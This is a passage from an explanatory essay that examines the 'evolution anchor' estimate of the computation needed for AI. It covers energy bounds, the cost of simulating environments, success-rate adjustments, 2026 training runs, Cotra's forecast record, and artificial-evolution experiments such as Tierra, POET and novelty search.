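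AI training has since become more efficient much faster than she assumed, roughly threefold a year according to Astral Codex Ten. But those gains came from training neural networks on data, and they may not help with simulating worms in soil.

### Starting from sunlight

Another approach starts with energy rather than a count of animals. All physical computation needs energy, and almost all the energy available to life comes from the Sun. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt review a calculation of this kind by Ege Erdil, then try to improve on it.

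Erdil's calculation relies on Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information. The minimum rises in proportion to temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero it is about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, enough for roughly 10⁴⁷ erasures at that temperature. Erdil then makes four reductions:

- a factor of 100, because Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, not 3
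- a factor of 100 to 1,000, because one FLOP takes many erasures
- a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, because real systems use far more energy than the minimum
- a factor of 100 to 1,000, because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution

Together these leave a range of 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ FLOP a year. Erdil settles on 10³⁶, which comes to 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years, or ten thousand times Cotra's figure.

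This bound is loose because Landauer's principle limits how much computation any machine could do with a given amount of energy, and animals did far less. Most sunlight warms rock and water or goes back into space, and no nervous system comes near the theoretical minimum energy use. The size of each reduction is also a rough guess.

Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a person. In one version they divide the energy in a person's food by the operations the brain performs, and in the other they use only the energy the brain consumes. They argue that a joule used by a person yields more computation than the average joule reaching Earth, so the result should still be an upper bound. They get 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP from food energy and 6 × 10⁴⁰ from brain energy, both slightly below Cotra's 10⁴¹. Their own version of the Landauer calculation gives an upper bound of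 6 × 10⁴⁶. Their best guesses are lower, at about 2 × 10³⁷ for food energy and 9 × 10³⁷ for brain energy.

The closeness to Cotra's figure is less reassuring than it looks. A brain that uses about 20 watts and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. If a billion years of Earth's energy budget, 4 × 10³³ joules, all powered such brains, they would perform 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The published figure is about three million times smaller, so it must depend on a much lower estimate of the brain's speed, only a small share of the energy reaching nervous systems, or both.

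A small share is reasonable because plants capture only part of the sunlight, animals eat only part of what grows, and nervous systems use only part of what animals eat. But the answer depends on how small that share is, so 2 × 10⁴⁰ is an estimate, not a physical limit. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft after spending about ten hours a week on it for two months.

### Bodies and surroundings

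Evolution tested organisms in the real world, so their bodies and surroundings did not have to be simulated. Engineers would have to simulate both or find a substitute, and the estimates based on neurons leave out the computation this would take. One critic, Jennifer Lin, argues that re-running evolution would require a complex environment, simulated bodies that connect brains to it, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored. She expects that the environment could account for a large part of the computation, but gives no figure.

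Another critic, Nuño Sempere, suggested using two existing simulations to estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment. A computer that runs the video game Minecraft well can perform about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and one that researchers used to simulate the global atmosphere can perform about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running these machines for a billion years would take 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is at most a few trillionths of Cotra's total. However, neither simulation includes the interactions of 10²¹ worms with their environment, such as pushing through soil and finding food.

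If simulating the neurons takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s, another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s could go to simulating their environment without changing the order of magnitude of the total. Spread over Earth's surface of about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that is nearly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per square metre. A ten-metre by ten-metre square would get almost 10¹² FLOP/s, about as much as a good graphics card can supply and enough to simulate fairly detailed physics.

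But with 10²¹ worms on the planet, each of those squares contains about 200 million. Each worm's share of the budget is 4,000 FLOP/s, less than half of what simulating its nervous system takes. If simulating each worm's surroundings took 10¹¹ FLOP/s, the environment would take 10³² FLOP/s, and the total would rise to 10⁴⁸ FLOP, ten million times the anchor. If only large animals needed detailed surroundings, and there were ten billion of them, the original budget would give each one 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic graphics.

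The environment could therefore account for a negligible share of the computation or most of it, depending on how much of a worm's world a simulation has to reproduce accurately. Cotra expects environments to take substantially less computation to run than the AI systems that learn in them. Shulman and Bostrom also lean towards a low estimate. They point out that AI programs often develop in very abstract settings, such as games or symbolic mathematics, and that a world designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. They also think a good test could measure an animal's competence with far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a whole lifetime would take. Robots in the real world would avoid the need for simulated physics, but they would have to operate in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

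At the high end of the estimates, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* proposes simulating everything down to molecules. As Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the calculation, it starts with 10¹⁰ people made of 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and allows one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt consider the factor of a million arbitrary. They also consider one FLOP per atom far too low, because atoms affect one another, so the computation needed rises faster than the number of atoms. The total is an upper limit of a sort, but it is so high that it rules out almost nothing.

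Ahuja and Schmidt originally hoped to find the least detailed world in which intelligence could still evolve. They gave up after about 15 hours, partly because they saw that success would remove the evolution anchor's appeal, which is that it starts from something that happened. An estimate for a smaller, simpler world would depend on a guess about what might have been enough.

### Which organisms to count

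Cotra describes her 10²⁵ FLOP/s as the computation of "our ancestors", but it is closer to that of all small animals. Her population figure of 10²¹ covers every nematode of every species alive today, and no single ancestral species is likely to have had that many members. Counting only our own line of descent would give a much smaller total for any plausible population and brain computation. For illustration, if our ancestors had an average population of a billion, each performing 10⁸ FLOP/s, they would have used 10³³ FLOP in all, a hundred-millionth of the anchor.

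The smaller count depends on knowing in hindsight which lineage became intelligent. Someone who re-ran evolution from the first nervous systems wouldn't know which lineage to keep, so they would have to simulate the failures too, including worms that seem irrelevant to how intelligence evolved. Other animals also affected which of our ancestors survived, as predators, prey and competitors.

Even so, counting every animal equally makes the estimate too high. An engineer simulating evolution could replace most worms with a simple rule for how much food the soil contains. Lineages that became clever independently, such as crows and octopuses, are better candidates for parallel attempts at intelligence, and they account for a tiny part of the total.

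The count could also be much larger, because it starts with neurons and leaves out single-celled life. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4–6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells alive today. If each counted as one FLOP/s, together they would perform half a million times as much computation as Cotra's worms. Over four billion years, the total would be about 6 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom give a good reason to leave early evolution out of the estimate. Much of it went into chemistry that engineers can skip. They don't need the molecules that supply cells with energy, for example, because computers run on electricity. The AI researcher Shane Legg likewise argued that what matters for AI began with nervous systems. Eric Baum disagreed in part, because he thought that before nervous systems appeared, evolution had already found a way to organize genomes that made later searching easier.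 If he is right, engineers who start with the first neurons have to supply that organization themselves or use computation to find it.

Cotra raises a related problem with her own total, which leaves out the computation needed to simulate what DNA does. In an animal with only a few neurons, simulating the DNA's activity might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Such animals account for most of the total, so the omission could matter a great deal.

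### Whether brain activity converts to FLOP

All the estimates based on nervous systems convert neural activity into a number of arithmetic operations, and experts disagree widely about the conversion rate. Ahuja and Schmidt report that estimates for a single human brain, collected by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, run from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Even if biologists knew exactly how many animals had ever lived, this uncertainty would leave estimates of the total spread over nearly ten orders of magnitude.

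A more basic difficulty is that a neuron has no natural FLOP count. The figure depends on which of the neuron's activities a computer has to imitate, and that depends on why it is imitating them. Ahuja and Schmidt call the conversion "weird" for this reason. They also distinguish how much computation evolution used from how much people would need to produce intelligence by a similar method, which critics of the anchor tend to mix up. Simulating a physical process can take far more energy than the process itself, so even an exact figure for evolution would not settle how much people would need.

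They also doubt the total because today's AI systems can do so much with so little computation. At 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the world's nematodes would use as much computation in about two seconds as it took to train GPT-4. This is evidence against treating operations in worms and in training runs as equally useful for producing intelligence, though GPT-4 also learned from human-written text.

The 10⁴¹ FLOP estimate is also a poor measure of how hard intelligence was to find, because worms account for most of it. Cotra's method would give almost the same total for Earth as for a planet where nothing more intelligent than a nematode ever evolved.

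## Adjusting the compute estimate for luck, waste and better search

The evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP covers a single planet, and one where intelligence did evolve. Two corrections would turn it into an estimate for engineers, and they pull in opposite directions. If most planets fail, engineers who copied natural selection would have to pay for many failures before they got a success. If they can search better than natural selection does, each attempt will cost them less. So

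expected computation = (one planet's total) ÷ (success rate per planet) ÷ (efficiency gain over natural selection)

The compute estimate is divided by the success rate because independent trials with a chance *p* of success take 1/*p* tries on average to succeed. A failed trial takes about as much computation as a successful one, since tiny animals do most of the computation on any planet that has them. When *p* is small, 1/*p* tries are enough only about 63 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of success takes about three times as many. But a factor of three hardly matters when the other numbers are uncertain by many powers of ten.

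A success rate of one in a million would multiply the compute estimate by 10⁶, and a billionfold efficiency gain would divide it by 10⁹, so together they would reduce it from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁸. The anchor is an upper bound for engineers who search this way only if their efficiency gain at least equals the number of planets they would otherwise have to simulate.

### Where the engineer starts

The compute total and the success rate have to cover the same stretch of history. The anchor starts with the first nervous systems, so the success rate has to be the chance of getting from there to human-level intelligence.

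Suppose, for illustration, that life arises on one planet in a billion, complex cells on one in a million planets with life, nervous systems on one in ten planets with complex cells, and human-level intelligence on one in a hundred planets with nervous systems. Starting from a lifeless planet, the success rate is 1 in 10¹⁸. An engineer who starts with the first nervous systems should expect to need only 100 runs, which raises the anchor to 10⁴³ FLOP. She can ignore the rarity of life and complex cells because a computer program needs neither a metabolism nor a cell nucleus. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that probably fewer than one planet in 10²⁴ succeeds, but their estimate can't be used directly in the formula because it includes the origins of life and of complex cells.

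Luck in the design of the first nervous systems is harder to escape, because a nervous system is part of what the engineer is trying to build, and someone has to specify what the first simulated ones are like. If most early designs were dead ends and Earth happened to get a good one, an engineer who made up a plausible design would probably get a dead end.

If evolution got lucky with neurons on Earth, AI designers could benefit from that luck by copying them, but only if the copy included whatever mattered. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons impressively well but could still be subtly wrong in a way that matters. They also suggest that the common ancestor of octopuses and humans may have had some obscure genetic or physiological mechanism that had no visible effect at the time but that every clever lineage later needed. They worry less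 about luck in the Earth's geology or the layout of the Solar System, because it seems unlikely to correspond to a serious problem for AI designers.

A rare language step also comes after the starting point, so it multiplies the compute needed by its full factor unless engineers can supply language themselves. Restarting from saved copies of promising runs would reduce the compute needed, as long as engineers could tell which runs were promising.

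### How SSA and SIA change the success rate

Suppose a forecaster considers four success rates equally likely for evolving general intelligence from the first nervous systems: 1 in 2, 1 in 1,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10¹². She then takes into account that she exists.

Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, her existence leaves the four success rates equally likely. The average number of runs is (2 + 10³ + 10⁶ + 10¹²)/4, or about 2.5 × 10¹¹, which raises the anchor to 2.5 × 10⁵² FLOP. Under SIA, she multiplies the probability of each success rate by the rate, because a higher rate means more observers like her. The 1-in-2 hypothesis then has a probability of 99.8 percent, and the average number of runs is 8.

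The gap is so large because SIA offsets the extra runs that bad luck requires. A hypothesis on which success is a million times rarer requires a million times as many runs, but SIA also makes it a million times less probable, so it adds no more to the average than any other hypothesis. In general, the expected number of runs is the average of 1/*p* under SSA and 1 divided by the average of *p* under SIA.

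The SSA average is a poor guide for planning because nearly all of it comes from the most pessimistic hypothesis. The probability that a given budget is enough is more useful. In this example, 3,000 runs would almost certainly succeed if either of the two optimistic hypotheses is true and almost certainly fail if either of the other two is, so a budget of 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP has slightly less than an even chance of success.

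SIA is also less reassuring than the example suggests, because advanced civilizations might run simulations containing vast numbers of observers. If a few civilizations used most of a galaxy's resources for this, they could produce about as many observers as one civilization in every solar system would. Beyond that point, more civilizations would add few observers, so SIA would no longer favour higher success rates. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, even under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude harder to evolve than if it arose once per solar system.

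SIA rules out a success rate of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but it still allows rates low enough to make re-running evolution hopeless. If a galaxy has 10¹¹ stars and intelligence evolves around only a few of them, the success rate could be as low as a few in 10¹¹. In the worst case, where all of that rarity comes after the first nervous systems, the anchor rises to between 10⁵¹ and 10⁵² FLOP.

Under SSA, we have to rely on the biological evidence to estimate evolution's success rate. That evidence is weakest at ruling out a very low rate for the earliest and latest steps, the design of the first nervous systems and the change from apes to people.

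### What natural selection wastes

Most natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Parasites and immune systems, for example, evolve against each other without making anything more intelligent. Better brains also use more resources, and Shulman and Bostrom note that they are even less worthwhile in deadly surroundings, because an animal that will probably die within weeks gains little from being able to learn. Useful changes to the brain then spread slowly, which delays later changes that depend on them.

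Natural selection is also an inefficient search. The same lethal mutations recur generation after generation, and testing one mutation doesn't spare a population from testing another with similar effects. A population can stay stuck on a low fitness peak indefinitely, whereas an engineer could notice this and widen the search, or set a graded series of intelligence tests.

It is possible to put rough sizes on a few of the savings:

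- Gradients. For a network with a billion parameters, backpropagation gets all the slopes for roughly the computation of three trials, where changing the parameters one at a time would take a billion. That saves a factor of up to 3 × 10⁸, though less in comparison with an evolving population, which also follows a rough gradient.
- Shorter tests. If a ten-minute test could replace a worm's two-week life, it would save a factor of about 2,000.
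- Irrelevant animals. In the earlier illustration, our own line of descent accounted for only 10³³ of the 10⁴¹ FLOP. Simulating nothing else would save a factor of 10⁸, but only for someone who knew in advance which lineage to keep.

Multiplied together, these reductions in compute come to almost 20 orders of magnitude. Nobody could count on all of it, partly because the reductions can also lower the success rate. A ten-minute test misses whatever an animal learns over its life, and an engineer who removes predators and competitors may remove the reason intelligence was useful.

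Shulman and Bostrom say that they can't estimate the savings even roughly, and that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They also say that the version of the argument based on evolutionary algorithms might need savings of as much as 30 orders of magnitude, which is roughly the gap between their highest estimate of the required speed and the speed of the fastest supercomputer at the time.

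A saving of 25 orders of magnitude isn't credible if the starting figure is Cotra's. It would reduce 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10¹⁶, which a graphics card running at 10¹² FLOP/s would finish in under three hours. If that were enough, someone would presumably have evolved a human-level mind by now. The saving is less implausible if the starting figure is the top of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, about 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, because that leaves 4 × 10²⁶. But much of the "saving" would then come from replacing very detailed models of neurons with simple ones. The size of the saving depends on how the original total was counted, so a saving worked out for one estimate of evolution's computation can't simply be applied to another.

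### Two illustrations

The cases below all start from 10⁴¹ FLOP and the first nervous systems. They are illustrations of the arithmetic, not estimates.

| Case | Success rate | Efficiency gain | Expected computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted anchor | 1 | 1 | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Optimistic | 1 in 2 | 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Pessimistic | 1 in a billion | 10⁵ | 10⁴⁵ FLOP |

In the optimistic case, evolution usually succeeds and engineers get the middle of Shulman and Bostrom's three savings. In the pessimistic case, engineers get only the smallest saving, and the step from apes to people needed a one-in-a-billion combination of genes, like the 30 genetic variants in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' example. The anchor is then ten thousand times too low to be an upper bound.

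The two results differ by almost 14 orders of magnitude, although neither case uses an extreme assumption by the standards of this literature. The date of the first nervous systems and the number of worms hardly affect the estimate by comparison.

### The largest training runs

AI developers have made much progress with far less computation than any of these figures. Bhatia (2026), in *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia*, an Italian reprint of a New York Times article, reports an estimate that training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took nearly 10²⁷ operations. That is over fifty million times as many as for GPT-1 in 2018. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this its largest training run yet and said it used more than 100,000 graphics chips.

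The figure for Astra is an estimate because the big AI companies don't publish the details of their training runs. Epoch AI still lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two figures differ by only a factor of two, and the evolution anchor is about a hundred trillion times larger than either. At the rate Cotra assumed, the world's nematodes would perform as much computation in 100 seconds as Astra's training used.

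More hardware alone is unlikely to close that gap. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in 20 years. But Bhatia reports that the energy needed to train the largest models is doubling every year, and researchers expect it to be comparable to New York's present consumption by 2030. Twenty years of doubling would multiply the energy needed by about a million.

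Astra's abilities are nevertheless far beyond what 100 seconds of worm evolution could be expected to produce. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. The best models of late 2026 can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

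This may not be human-level intelligence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees.

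### A loose bound or an unfair comparison?

On one reading, the evolution anchor was a very loose upper bound. If models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP can do this much, the remaining abilities seem unlikely to need a hundred trillion times as much. Cotra claimed only that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would probably be enough, so success with far less wouldn't contradict her.

It also wouldn't show that evolution had been likely to succeed. Suppose human-level AI turns out to need 10²⁹ FLOP. By the formula, the success rate multiplied by the efficiency gain would be 10¹². Evolution might succeed on nearly every planet while engineers search 10¹² times as efficiently, or it might succeed on one planet in a million while they search 10¹⁸ times as efficiently. We couldn't determine which was true from the training runs alone.

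The other reading is that the comparison is unfair, because language models learn from human writing. Evolution had no such text, and first had to produce the people who wrote it. How much this matters depends on what goes on the bill:

- The training run alone took about 10²⁷ FLOP.
- All human thought over the last 300,000 years, which produced the language and knowledge in the text, took roughly 10³⁵ FLOP at Cotra's rate for a human brain.
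- The evolution of the brains that did this thinking took 10⁴¹ FLOP, by the anchor's own reckoning.

Human researchers also did much of the search for good designs. If 100,000 of them worked on AI for ten years, their brains performed about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, thirty times as much as Astra's training run. The figure for the run also excludes the developers' failed experiments, whereas the evolution anchor includes the computation of every worm that died without descendants.

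A forecast of when engineers will build human-level AI can leave out most of this computation because the text and the researchers already exist, and for that purpose the anchor does look far too high. But an estimate of how hard intelligence is to find from scratch has to include it. The success of language models shows that a lot of general ability can be copied with relatively little computation once it exists, but it is weak evidence about how much computation a search would need without human data.

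However, the comparison is only partly unfair. A proof of an open problem isn't in the training text, so the models have learned more than how to repeat what people wrote. Even if we count all the computation behind human thought, the total is still a million times smaller than the anchor.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, objected to the whole approach soon after Cotra's report came out. He thinks engineers can learn little about the paths open to them from the path evolution took. As Scott Alexander recounts on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky distrusted the biological anchors and expected a new way of building AI to make the calculations irrelevant. Such a change wouldn't appear as a steady improvement in existing methods, just as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could in 1920.

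The efficiency gain in the formula compares natural selection with whatever method engineers are using, so it can't be estimated once and for all. Nobody can work out the engineers' next method from the number of worms that have lived. Similarly, birds showed that flight was possible, but the number of birds that had ever lived would not have helped anyone predict when the Wright brothers would succeed.

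This is a strong objection to using the anchor to predict a date. It is weaker against using the anchor as an upper bound, since a better method could only reduce the compute required. The bound's main weakness is that evolution may have reached intelligence through luck, and a new method doesn't remove that weakness unless it avoids the unlikely steps.

Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra forecast, because either existing methods would succeed quickly or people would find new ones in the meantime, and his argument didn't depend on which.

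### The forecast's record

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. By February 2026, when Alexander reviewed the forecast, most of the discussion had moved to dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander thinks she was right about most things, including how much would depend on computation, and that her main error was her estimate of how fast algorithms improve.

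His evidence is John Crox's 2025 check of Tom Davidson's later version of the model, using data from Epoch AI. Forecasters measure progress in effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, so the forecast of annual growth was too low by a factor of about three. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3, because they became about three times as efficient each year instead of the assumed 1.3 times. Faster growth in raw computation accounts for the other 1.3. Over six years, the error compounds to a factor of about 700. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for AGI instead of 2043.

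Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program that classifies images, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability that nobody can yet measure. The adjustment was reasonable, but it was in the wrong direction. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where people have already made the simplest improvements. Even the original 16-month halving time implies an improvement of only 68 percent a year, compared with the 200 percent that Crox reports.

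Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness at the time, though he mainly objected to the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper.

The late forecast isn't much evidence against the evolution anchor in particular. Astral Codex Ten points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the middle one barely changes the date. More efficient algorithms could bring the evolution anchor within reach sooner. With a threefold improvement each year, the compute reduction that Cotra expected to take 33 to 50 years would take ten and a half, if the same improvements helped an evolutionary search.

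### The reply to Alexander's review

Alexander says Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner, but thinks it happened because existing methods succeeded, not because of a new paradigm. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that there had been one. Since about 2024, models have been able to use much more computation to reason before they answer, which Cotra's method didn't measure. Alexander had mentioned this change and judged it too small to count. Others in the exchange agreed, because long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person. The growth in training runs partly supports Alexander. Astra's was nearly fifty times as large as GPT-4's, so longer reasoning has added to the progress from larger training runs without replacing it.

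The reply's more damaging objection is to the method. Multiplying rough guesses can work well if each guess is fairly close. With five factors, each typically off by a factor of two in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of less than five. But a single factor that nobody knows how to estimate makes the whole product unreliable, however good the others are. The evolution anchor has this problem. The time since the first nervous systems is known to within about a quarter and the number of worms to within about a factor of ten, but Shulman and Bostrom's three possible savings span 20 orders of magnitude, and the success rate might span more.

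The same critics took the inclusion of nematodes as a sign that the estimate was flawed, since the computation inside individual nematodes seems to have no bearing on how humans evolved. Nor were they reassured that the extreme anchors cancel out, because a method that produces absurd extremes gives people a reason to distrust its middle. Including irrelevant computation only makes an upper bound looser, but it does more harm to Cotra's average, which gives the evolution anchor a weight of 10 percent.

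David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment on the review that *Open Thread 422* quotes, found a similar problem in another part of Cotra's model. She had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She compared, among other things, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. The evolution anchor shares this weakness, because counting worms and seconds would also have given about 10⁴¹ FLOP in 2000, when engineers' search methods were far worse.

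## What artificial evolution and open-ended search have produced

People have been running small versions of evolution in computers since the 1950s. In one respect these are better evidence than Earth's history, because a researcher can repeat a run a thousand times, change one condition and count the failures, which observer selection hides on Earth. Many people who build these systems want open-ended search, which has no fixed final goal and keeps producing new and more complex results. Most of their systems have produced something surprising fairly quickly and then levelled off.

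### Programs that compete for memory

The organisms in Tierra, a system the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, were short programs that shared one block of computer memory. Ray wrote the first one by hand in 80 instructions. It measured its own length, reserved a free stretch of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and started the copy. The system gave each program a little processor time in turn, occasionally introduced errors, and deleted old or faulty programs when memory filled up. Ray set no goal, but programs that copied themselves sooner left more descendants.

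Shorter programs soon evolved because they took less time to copy. Some programs, about 45 instructions long, had no copying code of their own and ran a neighbour's instead. As these parasites spread, hosts evolved that could resist them, followed by programs that used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves, all without Ray having planned it.

Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began in 1993, also starts with a handwritten program that copies itself. Its main addition is a reward for useful computation, such as performing the logic functions in Lenski and colleagues' experiment.

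*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) calls Tierra's dynamics "limited but interesting". They were limited because a program could do better only by copying itself more efficiently or by exploiting another program. Once the main ways to do this had appeared, later changes were mostly variations on them. Ray later spread a version of Tierra over a network of computers, but the burst of complexity he hoped for didn't come. In Avida, a program that already performs every rewarded function can improve only by becoming more efficient. Researchers can add more rewarded functions, but then much of the novelty comes from the researchers.

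### How to tell whether evolution has stalled

Mutation keeps producing new genotypes, most of them useless, so counting them can't show whether useful adaptations are still evolving. In the early 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a better measure, called activity statistics. Each component, such as a gene or a whole genotype, has a counter that goes up by one for every time step the component is present. Useless components usually disappear early, so a high count suggests that selection has kept a component because it helps.

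Some components last a long time by luck. To measure how long luck alone can preserve them, researchers run a "shadow" version of the system with the same numbers of births, deaths and mutations, but choose at random which individuals die and which reproduce. Components that build up more activity than luck can explain count as adaptations. Evolution counts as unbounded if new adaptations keep appearing and total activity keeps growing. When Bedau, Packard and colleagues applied the test in the late 1990s, they found unbounded evolution in the fossil record of animal families but in none of the artificial systems they examined.

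The comparison is open to dispute because a family of animals and a computer genotype are very different components, and the choice of component affects the result. A finite run also can't show that growth will never stop. The most damaging objection is that passing the test evidently doesn't require anything like the complexity of the biosphere. In 1999 Carlo Maley described very simple models with unbounded activity, and in 2001 Alastair Channon reported that his system Geb, whose creatures move, fight and reproduce on a grid, passed too.

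Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. Suppose an observer has studied everything a system produced up to time *t* and tries to predict what it will produce at a later time *T*. Call the average error ℓ(*t*, *T*). The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

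- Novelty: for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later time *T*′ at which the error is larger, so ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: studying the system for longer reduces the error for any given *T*.

A television that shows random static is not open-ended, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the static has nothing more to learn. Nor is one that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of static, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

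This definition excludes pure noise but sets no minimum rate of novelty. For example, an error of 1 − *t*/*T* satisfies both conditions, even though the observer would have to wait twice as long each time for an equally surprising product. Hughes and colleagues partly address this by adding a time horizon. They describe AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated 3D world, as open-ended for about one month of training, after which its new abilities began to level off.

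### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley thought the goal itself was one cause of stalling. They tested this by evolving small neural networks to steer simulated robots through mazes. The obvious fitness score is how close a robot ends up to the exit. In their harder maze this score was deceptive, because dead ends ran close to the exit and the real route first led away from it. Selecting for closeness therefore filled the population with robots stuck in dead ends.

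Novelty search scores each robot by how far its final position is from those of the most similar robots, past and present, regardless of where the exit is. A robot that reaches a new corridor therefore scores better than one that reaches a familiar dead end, even if the corridor is farther from the exit.

Lehman and Stanley (2011) report that novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. Selection for closeness to the exit solved it in 3 of 40, no better than random selection, which solved it in 4 of 40.

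The maze's walls contributed a lot to novelty search's success. A closed maze has a limited number of places to end up, so a search for new places eventually reaches the exit. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search using the ordinary score. Lehman and Stanley had also chosen to measure novelty by final position, which is the right measure for a maze. Nobody knows an equally good measure for general intelligence, and there are far more ways to behave than places in a maze.

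### POET

In 2019 Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced a system that makes its own problems. POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, evolves obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged walkers that try to cross them. It works as follows:

1. Start with one flat course and one untrained walker.
2. When a walker does well enough, copy its course and change it slightly, for instance with a wider gap, a taller stump or rougher ground.
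3. Discard new courses that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, and prefer those least like earlier ones.
4. Train each walker on its own course with evolution strategies.
5. From time to time, try walkers on one another's courses, and replace the resident walker if a visitor does better.

One POET walker had learned to cross flat ground with a knee dragging. POET transferred a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up, and this upright walker later did better on the flat course than the original. More training on flat ground alone had left the walker kneeling. POET's walkers also crossed courses that the same training method couldn't solve when it started on them directly. Intermediate problems made a large difference, as they did in Avida, but POET found them itself.

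People still decided what POET's courses could contain. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off once its walkers can cross every terrain its settings allow. In 2020 Wang and colleagues replaced the fixed list of settings with a small neural network that generates the terrain. The new version kept producing new, solvable courses after the original had slowed down, but its walkers still only walked.

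### Self-copying programs from random code

In Tierra and Avida, a person writes the first program that can copy itself, so neither system models the origin of life. Other researchers have looked for systems in which such programs appear on their own. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea to Nils Barricelli, whose self-copying structures emerged from simple interacting numbers. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza later found self-copying programs by random search.

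Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a very simple programming language. In each round, the computer joins the programs into random pairs, runs each pair as one program for up to 8,192 steps, and splits it again. Programs can overwrite themselves and their partners. Nothing rewards copying, but a program that writes itself over its partner becomes more common.

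The researchers ran each of four versions 1,000 times and counted how often self-copying programs took over.

| Version | Epochs | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs, with mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random programs, with mutation | 128 | 3 in 1,000 |
| One handwritten self-copier added | 128 | 22% |

The short runs rarely succeeded, so most of the self-copiers were not present at the start. Because takeovers happened without mutation, the researchers concluded that programs had built self-copiers mainly by modifying themselves and one another.

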